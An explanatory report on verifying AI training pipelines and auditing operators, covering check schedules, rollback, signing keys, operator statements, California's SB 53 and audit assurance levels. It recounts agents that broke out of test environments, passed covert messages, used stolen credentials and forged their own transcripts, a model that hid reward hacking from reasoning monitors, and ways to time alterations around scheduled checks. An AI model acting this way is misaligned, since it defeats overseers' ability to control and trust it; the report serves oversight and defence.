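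A reviewer should check every change to certain parts of the pipeline, including the graders, the monitoring, the software that writes the log, the list of approvers and the limits themselves. If three of the agents' 20 daily changes fell outside the limits, reviewing those three at 15 minutes each would take 45 minutes a day. Over 90 days that comes to about 68 hours, compared with 450 hours for reviewing every change.

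Once a week, the reviewer should also look at the overall difference between the current pipeline and the last version a person approved. This is easier to judge than a list of 140 separate edits, but the reviewer still needs the list. If an agent loosened a grader on Tuesday and restored it on Thursday, there would be no overall difference, but the model would have trained for two days on the wrong scores.

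An attacker who knows the schedule can also restore an altered file just before each comparison. Adding comparisons at random times makes this riskier for the attacker. If the attacker alters a grader for six hours, one comparison at a random time that day has a 25% chance of catching the change.

### How often to check

Comparing digests takes little compute and will almost certainly reveal a changed file that is still in place, so an operator can do it every hour. Other checks, such as replaying part of the training or reviewing a sample of new data, take more time or compute and can miss an alteration or raise a false alarm. The operator has to choose more carefully how often to run them.

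Suppose a verifier runs such a check every day for 180 days, and each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm during the run is 1 − 0.99^180, or 84%, and the average number is 1.8. An operator who halts the run at every alarm should therefore expect to halt it once or twice even if nothing is wrong.

Now suppose someone makes an alteration that keeps affecting the training, and each daily check has a 10% chance of catching it. The verifier will need 1/0.1 = 10 checks on average, or 10 days. The chance of missing the alteration 30 times in a row is 0.9^30, or about 4%, so the chance of catching it by day 30 is over 95%.

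This calculation assumes that the checks are independent, for example because each uses a new random sample. If a check cannot detect a certain kind of alteration, repeating the check will not reveal it.

More frequent checks find alterations sooner but cost more and raise more false alarms. To compare the options, suppose the 180-day run costs $100 million, or about $556,000 a day. Each check costs $10,000, and each false alarm stops training for half a day. Half of all such runs suffer one continuing alteration, whether by accident or design, and once the operator finds it, it can work out when it began and discard the training since then. With T days between checks, the expected cost is about:

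cost = $2.3 million ÷ T + $2.8 million × T

The first part is for checks and false alarms, and the second is for discarded training.

| Time between checks | False alarms in 180 days, on average | Delay before detection, on average | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 7.2 | 2.5 days | $10 million |
| 1 day | 1.8 | 10 days | $5 million |
| 1 week | 0.3 | 70 days | $20 million |

The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, at an interval of about 0.9 days, so a daily check is close to ideal here. If only one run in 20 were altered, the best interval would be nearly three days. Improving the check can save more than adjusting the interval. If each check had a 50% chance of catching the alteration instead of 10%, the best interval would be two days, and the expected cost would fall to about $2.3 million.

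These figures cover only wasted computing. If the alteration could plant a backdoor in a widely used model, the harm could be far greater, and the operator should check more often than this formula gives. An alteration made ten days before the end of the run has a 35% chance of going undetected in all ten remaining daily checks, so the operator should run more checks on the saved records before releasing the model.

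Checking during training can be much faster. Liu and Sharma's system replays 1% of updates, chosen at random as the run proceeds. If an alteration affected every update, the system would replay an affected one after 100 updates on average, or about ten minutes in the earlier example run, which made 625 updates an hour. But replay compares the training with the recorded data and code. If someone edited a grader and the system accurately recorded the edited version, the replay would match, and only a comparison with the approved version would reveal the change.

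### How much training to discard

When a check finds a real alteration, the operator has to return to a checkpoint from before it began. A pass from a weak check is little evidence that a checkpoint is clean. If the 10% check raises a true alarm on day 100, the alteration may have been there for weeks. Assuming it was equally likely to begin on any earlier day, the operator would have to go back 29 days to be 95% sure of reaching a clean checkpoint, discarding about $16 million of training.

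Good records can reduce this. If the operator has kept a daily copy of the code and settings for the past 30 days, it can check the middle copy for the alteration, then search the earlier or later half in the same way. Five comparisons are enough to find the day the alteration began. The operator also needs the checkpoints. For the earlier example of a model with 32 billion weights, keeping one 384-gigabyte checkpoint a day for 30 days takes about 11.5 terabytes, which is very little for an organisation that can afford the run.

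Undoing an alteration and carrying on from the latest checkpoint may not be enough, because the model may already have learned from the alteration. This may have happened before the break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents were using a shared software service to leave one another messages, which OpenAI had not intended. According to OpenAI, it took the compromised service offline on 5 July and tightened its rules over that day and the next, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents found a new way to leave messages. OpenAI had trained the model behind them while the earlier message board was available. This does not prove that the model learned the habit during that training, but it is a good reason to suspect training from the affected period even after the environment is repaired.

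An altered model can also contaminate other work. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a company discovering that its coding agent has been compromised for nine months, so nobody can trust any software the agent wrote in that time. In a training pipeline, a suspect checkpoint may have written graders or generated examples for other models. The operator has to use the manifests to find everything that depended on that checkpoint, and may have to discard some of it too.

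### Keeping the agents away from keys and logs

These checks are worth little if the working agents can edit the baseline or sign their own approvals. OpenAI reports that in July 2026 its models broke into the company's research infrastructure during cybersecurity tests. The independent investigation that Greenblatt reported did not cover the later attacks on that infrastructure, so the evidence for them comes from OpenAI, the operator.

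The signing keys should be on separate machines that the agents cannot log in to. An agent can submit a change to such a machine, but the signing software should sign it only after the approver has confirmed its exact digest. The log writer should also run separately and accept new entries without letting agents edit old ones.

Likewise, the program that carries out an agent's commands should write and sign the record of them from outside the agent's environment. If the agent produces the only record, it can leave out a command or invent one, and METR found forged records in the July transcripts.

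Each agent should also have its own password or access token, which expires when its task ends. If agents share a credential, a log can show that someone changed a file but not which agent did it. In OpenAI's case, many research workloads used the same credential for the software service, and the company removed it from new workloads in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company has since reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active when nobody needs them.

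Somebody also has to act on the alarms. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the software service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI discovered the unauthorised account and the changed configuration on 5 July, nine days after the agents gained access. Detection was no faster the second time. Agents reached the internet on 8 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity eleven days later, on 19 July.

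Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. This rule would probably have led to a pause on 27 June, because the staff on call had already linked the alert to agents misusing the service.

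### What OpenAI reports about its new controls

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is the company's own account of how it now controls models from training to release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), summarises it in detail. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. An internal safety group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

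During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment training alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and monitors all their output. If a model reaches the internet, the system alerts the security team and stops the job automatically. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out, which tests whether the barriers still work after the environment changes.

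A central system called Control Room can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It acts on the machines that run the models, so it does not depend on researchers building a stop function into each program. OpenAI's *Control Room* adds that output also stops if the system itself fails. Similarly, a pipeline should stop if the program that compares it with its approved state fails, so that an attacker cannot avoid the comparison by crashing the program. However, an ordinary software fault can then halt an expensive run.

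A 35-second halt does not help much if the decision to use it takes hours. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI reports that its monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

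These controls should make it harder for agents to tamper with a pipeline, and the September case suggests that detection has become much faster since July. But the controls mostly concern what models can access and do, so an outsider cannot use them to confirm that the settings in use on a given day were the approved ones. The figures also come from OpenAI itself.

### Can AI agents do the checking?

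Much of this work is probably more than people can do. Checking whether any two of the 1,800 changes made over 90 days were harmful together would mean considering about 1.6 million pairs. An AI reviewer can at least attempt this and can read transcripts around the clock, which is also why METR relied on a model for much of its analysis of the July break-in.

OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. In its monitoring, simple detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to AI investigators, which use more computing. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that AI testers escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that were meant to be isolated.

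AI agents still fail often enough to need supervision. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its coding agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs. That figure measures how often they finish ordinary work without help, so their success against someone who is hiding an alteration could be much lower. They also do worse on longer tasks. In October they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Working out how a week of changes fits together is likely to be one of the longer tasks.

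Adding more copies of the same AI checker helps less than adding checkers whose mistakes are independent, because the copies learned from the same data and tend to make the same mistakes. If each checker misses 20% of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, two checkers will both miss only 4%. But suppose each copy still misses 20%, with 10% of harmful changes invisible to every copy and the rest of each copy's misses independent. Two copies would then both miss about 11%, and a hundred copies would still all miss 10%.

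Tampering makes this worse. If the working agents and the checkers run on the same backdoored model, the phrase that triggers the harmful change might also make the checkers approve it. Misaligned copies might recognise each other's work and let it pass. A model from another developer is less likely to share these faults, though it may have learned from the same poisoned web pages. An older model whose digest was logged before the run began cannot have been affected by anything during the run, but it may be too weak to understand what a newer model has done.

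The checker also must read material that the working agents wrote, which could include instructions meant to mislead it. An ordinary program should therefore list the differences between the old and new files, so the checker does not have to rely on an agent's description of its own change. The checker should be able to raise an alarm or pause the run, but it should not have the keys to approve a change to a grader or to the monitoring. People should also review a random sample of the changes it passed, since reviewing only its alarms would not reveal what it missed.

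## What an operator's statement can and cannot establish

An AI checker, like any other verifier, can examine only the records it receives. Some facts about a training run are not in any record, such as why an engineer chose a setting or whether somebody kept a second copy of the model. The verifier has to ask the operator about these, and the reply is an operator statement.

### What a statement is good for

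Suppose the operator of the earlier example run signs this statement: "The 576 files in manifest B are the only data we used to train the finished model." The statement does not prove anything, but it commits the operator to a claim that someone can later prove false. If someone discovers that the run also used a 577th file, the operator can no longer reply that it never promised to use only the listed files.

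The signature also makes a named person responsible for the claim. If the head of training has to sign, that person has a reason to question the data team first, and the data team has a reason to check before answering. Without a named signatory, an operator can blame a contractor or an AI agent when the claim turns out to be wrong.

A statement can also supply facts that outsiders cannot find. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An admission like this deserves more weight than a reassurance, because operators rarely gain by inventing facts that make them look bad.

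### How a statement fails

File 577 can show each of the ways in which a statement lets a verifier down:

- **The operator lies.** Management knows about file 577 and signs anyway.
- **The operator is mistaken.** An insider hid the file, and the head of training honestly believes that there were only 576.
- **The operator leaves something out.** It signs "We trained the model on the 576 files in manifest B", which is true as far as it goes.
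- **The wording is too narrow.** It signs "Nobody altered any file in the approved dataset". This is also true, because file 577 was never in the approved dataset.

The verifier can prevent many omissions and narrow wordings by drafting the statement itself. It can include words such as "only" and "every", and require the operator to list any exceptions or state that there were none. If the operator refuses to sign the broader version, the verifier knows where to investigate further.

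Better drafting does nothing about lies and mistakes. Penalties can discourage lies, but an operator that does not know about file 577 will sign whatever the penalty. Mistakes are likely to become more common as agents take over the work. A person who signs for a run with 1,800 changes will have seen few of them and may rely on summaries the agents wrote.

### Management's word in a financial audit

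Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for decades. A company's managers know things that no auditor can find in the accounts, such as whether they intend to sell a factory. Two standards therefore require auditors to get management's answers in writing: International Standard on Auditing 580, used in many countries, and AS 2805, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

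Under ISA 580, managers must confirm in a letter to the auditor that they have met their responsibility for the accounts, given the auditor all relevant information and access, and recorded every transaction. They must date the letter as close as practicable to the date of the auditor's report, but not after it, so that it covers anything they learned during the audit. Under AS 2805, the chief executive and the chief financial officer should normally sign such letters.

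An auditor cannot rely on management's representation letter alone. Under ISA 580, the letter is necessary but not sufficient evidence for anything it covers, and even a reliable letter does not reduce the auditor's other work. Under AS 2805, the letter likewise cannot replace audit procedures. If it conflicts with other evidence, the auditor has to investigate and may have to reconsider everything else the same managers have said.

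Under ISA 580, if managers refuse to sign a statement confirming their responsibilities or the completeness of their records, the auditor must disclaim an opinion, which means announcing that it cannot say whether the accounts are right. This is serious for a company that needs investors or loans.

A verifier of AI training could adopt most of this. The operator might confirm in a letter that the log includes every run that contributed to the released model, that the verifier has had access to all relevant records, and that the operator knows of no unapproved alterations except those on an attached list. The operator would sign the letter just before the verifier issued its report.

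The main difference is that an auditor has more outside sources to ask. An auditor who doubts a company's cash balance can write to the bank. A verifier who doubts a list of training data can ask a data supplier or a cloud company, but often nobody outside the operator knows the answer. An operator that has kept no commitments or tamper-evident log is therefore asking the verifier to rely on its letter for things that auditors are not supposed to accept on a letter alone.

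### When a false statement is illegal

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, meaning those that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It has extra rules for large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains the law's main duties, forbids frontier developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

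This rule would not cover many statements about a training pipeline. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk roughly as the danger that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The rule probably would not cover a false claim that the training data contained no medical records. It is more likely to cover a false claim about protecting weights, because a large developer's framework must describe how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders. The section has no matching requirement for datasets, settings or graders.

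The rule also exempts a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a developer that sincerely repeats a claim it never checked might still be liable, though a court would have to decide what checking was reasonable.

Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that amendments added the good-faith exemption, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Removing contractors matters because they often prepare training data. An analysis from the California Legislature records that another amendment dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The law therefore punishes some false statements but does not require an independent check of whether statements are true.

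The fine is also small for companies of this size. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the law, explains that the state's Attorney General enforces it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a false statement had a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine would be at most $100,000. That would not deter the operator in the earlier example, who stood to gain $10 million by secretly training on medical records. Most of the deterrence would have to come from the risk of losing customers or being reported by employees, who have legal protection if they report a violation.

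A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that liability for false statements will make it safest for companies not to mention catastrophic risk at all, in interviews or on their websites. This is a fair worry about voluntary remarks, which are sometimes the most informative. It applies less to formal documents, because the law requires large developers to publish a framework and, for each new model, a summary of their risk assessments. But each developer writes its own framework, so it can still choose commitments vague enough to be hard to break.

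SB 53 lets a developer remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it has to publish. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. This rule is sensible, but it would be stronger if the developer also had to publish a digest of the full version on the same day as the redacted one, so that an investigator could later confirm that nobody had rewritten the full version.

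Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models that deliberately or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. Because the rule covers incomplete answers, it is harder for a provider to avoid a fine by leaving things out.

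General laws may apply to an operator's statements even when AI-specific laws do not. The title page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances of robust monitoring and of test environments secure enough to contain its models. The court has yet to rule on these allegations. The case also shows why vague assurances are poor evidence, because the two sides could agree on every event and still disagree about whether the monitoring was "robust".

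### A sincere statement that would have been false

Google, like OpenAI, avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. A model penalised for describing bad behaviour may stop describing it but continue doing it. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that, in one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

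The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words connected with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the fault, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty was probably the cause. The run was small and was not part of any production model.

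Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was cheating less when it was cheating more. An operator relying on that monitor could have sincerely reported an improvement.

If, before the run, an engineer at Google had signed the statement "Our graders do not penalise the model's written reasoning", they would have believed it. Questioning them would not have uncovered the fault, because they would not have been lying.

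A little arithmetic shows what such a sentence is worth. Let d be the chance that the operator's own checks would find a fault, and h the chance that it would then admit to it. An operator with a faulty run will still sign a clean statement with probability 1 − d × h. If an operator with a sound run always signs, then:

chance of a fault after the statement = prior × (1 − d × h) ÷ (prior × (1 − d × h) + 1 − prior)

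Suppose there is a 5% chance that a pipeline has a fault before its operator signs a statement that it knows of none. If the operator is honest but has checked nothing, the chance is still 5% after it signs. If its checks would find 80% of faults, an honest signature lowers the chance to about 1%. With the same checks, but an operator that would admit to only half of the faults it found, the chance is about 3%. Legal penalties can make an operator more likely to admit what it finds, but it needs better checks to find more faults. A verifier should therefore ask what the operator did to look for tampering, and should give no weight to "we have no evidence of tampering" until it knows.

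So the engineer's sentence would have been no evidence of what happened in Google's run, but it would still have had some use. Once Google found the penalty, the sentence would have established that the penalty was an accident and not a change of policy. It would also have given a verifier something specific to test, for example by planting an unusual phrase in some of the reasoning and looking for it in the text that the grader received.

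### METR at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much an outside inquiry can depend on operator statements, even when the operator cooperates. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reports that he conducted the investigation with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

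OpenAI set the period the three could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. The three could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report.

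The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they relied on transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning that the company gave them, about 80 at first and then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. It attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to contradict this, but the attestation was an operator's statement that was not backed by a signed report from a chip.

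But a collection of unredacted transcripts can leave out most of what happened. On their second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some that the search had missed, the transcripts covered only about 30% of the activity.

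The investigators had already asked for broader data. OpenAI said that collecting it would take substantial extra time, and the investigators agreed to go ahead with what they had as long as they could describe the gaps. After they described the gaps in their second draft, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple search for use of the message board. Some overlapped with the earlier ones, and the total came to about 1,300.

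This time, the investigators traced 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in the collection, and 93 of them to the exact action. One failure in 100 is consistent with up to about 4.7% of the messages having come from agents outside the collection. The investigators concluded that the agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. The transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of that activity, because many had gaps.

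This test is worth copying because it replaced a vague assurance of completeness with a number. One weakness is that OpenAI supplied both sets of records. The investigators also found that agents had exchanged some information outside the message board.

The larger collection also changed the findings. The investigators did not discover the agents' forgeries until the third visit. The forgeries affected at least 96 transcripts, or over 7%. Every case they found was a small, easily spotted experiment, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's assurance does not help here, even if entirely true, because it concerned what the company's staff had done to the transcripts, not what its agents had done.

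The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct them within its limits of time and computing. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent saw a clock. They tested this method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it from its neighbours. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, though the largest error was about nine hours. OpenAI then retrieved exact times for 20 actions, which broadly agreed with the estimates.

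Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators could not read them all. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. One of these analysts overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. A third described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the agent had been deceptive. The investigators did not catch any analyst lying, but they were not confident they would have. A verifier who uses the operator's own model to analyze the operator's records is, to some extent, relying on another operator statement.

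| Claim | Who vouched for it | What the investigators checked | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transcripts were unredacted | OpenAI | They noticed no evidence of redaction | Whether a careful redaction would have been noticeable |
| The agents in the collection were responsible for nearly all the message-board activity | The investigators, using OpenAI's data | They traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the collection | Agents that communicated only in other places |
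| The transcripts showed what the agents really did | Nobody | An AI search found falsified entries in at least 96 | Subtler or larger falsifications |
| The copy of the message board was intact | OpenAI gave the date of the copy, 20 July | They found attempts to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded | Changes by agents that had gained administrator access by 19 July |
| The estimated times were accurate | The investigators | They compared 20 with exact times from OpenAI | Stretches with few known times, where errors could reach hours |
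| The main model was not intended for production | OpenAI | Nothing, as this was out of scope | Whether it would have influenced production models, for example by generating their training data |
| The AI analysts read the transcripts correctly | The investigators, in part | They checked samples by hand | Errors or deception that they did not notice |
| OpenAI's redactions of the report hid nothing important, except where noted | The investigators | They had seen the text before redaction | Readers cannot check this for themselves |

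The sixth row matters most for a training pipeline. A research model that is "not intended for production" may never reach a customer, but it can still affect later models if it writes their training examples or graders. A verifier would want a broader statement, such as "No output of this model has entered the training of any other model".

OpenAI could have made the evidence in the first row much stronger with little effort. If its logging software had published a digest of each transcript during the run, the investigators could have confirmed that nobody had edited the files since, but not that the entries were true when written.

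### Was it worth accepting these terms?

Critics objected more to the conditions of the investigation than to the investigators' work. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, complain that OpenAI decided who would investigate and what they would see, despite having a large financial stake in the outcome. They point out that three people had six days, could not use the model behind about 95% of the agents, and could not examine activity from before 26 June, although it had started weeks earlier. They also quote Greenblatt, who half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation" because AI did so much of the analysis. They credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders at all and accept that there may have been legitimate reasons for the limits.

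Greenblatt and the other investigators say they were under pressure because METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and a harsh report might persuade other companies not to let anyone in after their next incident. They acknowledge that this influenced some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their main conclusions and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

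This admission is to METR's credit, but it reduces the report's value, because a reader cannot tell which sentences would have been more critical if METR had not needed another invitation. The effect is probably strongest in tone and emphasis, and weakest in the counts and tests, which others with the same data could repeat.

Without the outside reviewers' restricted access, OpenAI's own account would probably have been the only one available in August. thezvi (2026), a commentator who reviewed both reports in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought that OpenAI's mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the most important questions unanswered. He found the outside report far more alarming. Restricted access therefore produced a good deal of information that the operator's statement alone did not.

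Legal powers do not necessarily produce better evidence, at least not quickly. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information from OpenAI in late September. According to the state's complaint, filed about seven weeks later, its subpoenas had produced only some public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is right, three invited researchers saw more of the raw evidence in under three weeks than the state obtained by legal demand. However, the complaint is one side's account, and a company facing legal action has reason to hand over as little as it can.

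Still, a state does not need to be invited back. It can choose its own questions and dates, and it can ask a court to enforce its demands. Jackson and Ford report that Cotra, one of the three investigators, similarly thinks nobody should have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily. The arguments for accepting OpenAI's terms in August are good, but they depend on the fact that no one could demand more.

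### From a bare assurance to a testable claim

The statements below all concern the kind of fault that Google found. They run from the least useful to the most useful.

1. "We take the integrity of our training very seriously." Nobody could prove this false, so it establishes nothing.
2. "We do not penalise our models for what they write in their reasoning." This is a policy. If someone finds a run that broke it, the operator can call that run an exception and keep the sentence on its website.
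3. "No grader penalised written reasoning in any run that contributed to Model A." A single counterexample would disprove this. The word "contributed" also brings in runs whose models wrote training examples for Model A. But the verifier cannot tell whether the operator checked or merely assumed.
4. "Between 1 March and 30 June 2026, no grader received the written reasoning in any run that contributed to Model A, with the one exception listed below. I inspected the inputs of all 41 graders on 3 July." The head of training signs and dates this version. The verifier now knows who is responsible, which period the claim covers and how the signatory knows, so it can judge how likely that inspection was to find a fault. It still has to take the signatory's word that the inspection took place.
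5. The same signed statement, with digests of the graders' code, their settings and every input they received. The operator entered these digests in a tamper-evident log during the runs, with outside witnesses, and agrees to produce any input the verifier chooses. The verifier can pick 100 inputs at random, match them to their digests and look for written reasoning. If 5% of the inputs contained any, the chance of missing it would be about 0.6%. A run that the operator never logged would escape this test, and for that part of the claim the verifier still has only the signature.

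## Designing an audit of the checks

A verifier who picks 100 grader inputs tests one claim about one part of the pipeline. An audit combines many such tests into a conclusion others can rely on. It also has to examine the operator's own checks, because they run every day, while an auditor may be on site for only a few weeks. If the auditor has measured how often those checks catch an alteration, a year without an alarm is evidence that the pipeline was not altered. Without that measurement, the lack of alarms may only mean that the checks were not working.

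*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out how outsiders could audit a leading developer's safety and security practices as a whole. Much of its advice also suits a narrower audit of a training pipeline. Such an audit could have nine steps: scope, access, direct evidence, evidence taken on trust, samples, timing, interviews, tests and the report.

### From scope to report

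The auditor and the operator first write down which runs the audit covers, which claims the operator makes about them, and the smallest alteration that would matter for each claim. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about the model it examined and still mislead, because a developer also keeps other checkpoints, research models and versions for particular customers. The auditor should therefore get a list of every run above an agreed amount of computing and choose for itself which ones to examine. It should also fix its tests and pass marks before it sees any results. Publishing a digest of this plan would reveal any later change to it.

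Next, the two sides agree on access to systems, records and people. Operators have good reason to fear leaks, so the most sensitive material can stay on site, where a few named auditors read it on monitored computers. This would be a big change, since Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that outside evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data or even basic documentation of the training. They recommend that auditors count a refusal of access without adequate justification against the operator, as financial auditors do.

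The auditor then collects as much evidence as it can without the operator's help. It can calculate digests from the files on the machines, get the log's signed roots from the outside witnesses, download certificates from the chip manufacturer and ask the power company for the cluster's electricity records.

The auditor will still have to take the operator's word for some things. The auditor should list each such statement, with the name of the person who vouched for it and the conclusions that would fail if it were false. A typical entry is that no unlogged run contributed to the model.

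As with replays, the auditor should choose random samples only after the operator has committed to the records, which here include every checkpoint, grader input and change record. If the operator cannot produce a chosen item, the auditor should count it as a mismatch, because otherwise the operator could hide a problem by claiming to have lost the records that reveal it.

Some visits should be unannounced, since an operator that knows the date can hide alterations beforehand. Every day should have the same chance of a surprise visit, because if the number per year is fixed, the operator knows after the last one that no more will come that year. If the daily chance is 1 in 30, the auditor will come about 12 times a year, and an alteration that lasts ten days has a 29% chance of overlapping with a visit.

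The auditor also needs to interview staff. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that auditors with a million documents get no more done than auditors with none, and that they mainly need access to staff. The auditor should choose the interviewees, including junior engineers, contractors and on-call staff, and interview each one without a manager present. The auditor can ask several people the same factual question, such as who can switch off the rule that blocks unlogged jobs, and compare their answers with each other and with the written policy.

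The auditor can also question the operator's AI agents, but their answers count as operator statements and may depend on who is asking. According to Krywko, the non-profit laboratory Transluce found in August 2026 that models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employees, though the effects were small on average.

The auditor repeats a sample of the operator's checks, from digest comparisons to replays, and sees whether the results differ. It also tests the finished model and measures how often the operator's checks catch alterations. Brundage and colleagues want operators to promise not to view, keep or train on the auditor's test material without permission, because a model that has learned a test can pass it without being sound.

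The audit report gives the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning, and the recommendations. It should also list what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access. The operator can correct factual errors in a draft, but the auditor should record the operator's objections and how it dealt with them.

An audit can include all nine steps and still do each of them poorly. Readers can often tell this from the published report, which is usually all they see.

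| Step | A weak version | How a reader would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The operator picks one well-kept model | The report names a product but gives no digest, dates or list of other runs |
| Access | The auditor reads policies in a shared folder | The report describes documents but no machine, file or log entry |
| Direct evidence | The operator's staff run the commands and send screenshots | "The company provided" appears beside nearly every fact |
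| Evidence taken on trust | The auditor mixes the operator's statements with its own findings | The report has no list of what the auditor relied on |
| Samples | The operator picks them, or learns the choice before it has fixed the records | The report gives the sample's size but not who chose it or when |
| Timing | The operator hears the dates weeks ahead | The report does not mention how much notice the operator had |
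| Interviews | Managers pick a few senior colleagues and sit in | The list of job titles has no engineers, contractors or on-call staff |
| Tests | The auditor confirms only that the checks exist | The report calls controls "in place" but has no count of alterations caught and missed |
| Report | The operator softens the conclusions | The summary has no exclusions, reservations or expiry date |

### Four levels of assurance

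Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale for how much confidence an audit gives. The levels differ in the audit's length and the auditor's access, but most importantly in how dishonest an operator could be before the audit's conclusion became unreliable.

| Level | What the auditor assumes about the operator | Time and access | When it might be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
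| AAL-1, limited | Its statements are largely true | Weeks to a few months. The auditor queries several versions of a model and receives written statements about training | Already feasible in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | It is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the sampled areas are typical | Months. Samples of training logs, some training data, computing records and interviews across teams | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
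| AAL-3, high | It may conceal things or cut corners, but it has not compromised the monitoring | Years. All weights and training data, continuous monitoring, and authority to examine anything | Possibly early 2027, with major investment |
| AAL-4, very high | It has ample resources and will use any opportunity to cheat | Continuous. Several independent teams, surprise inspections and physical tests of the hardware | Possibly late 2027, with major investment |

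They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

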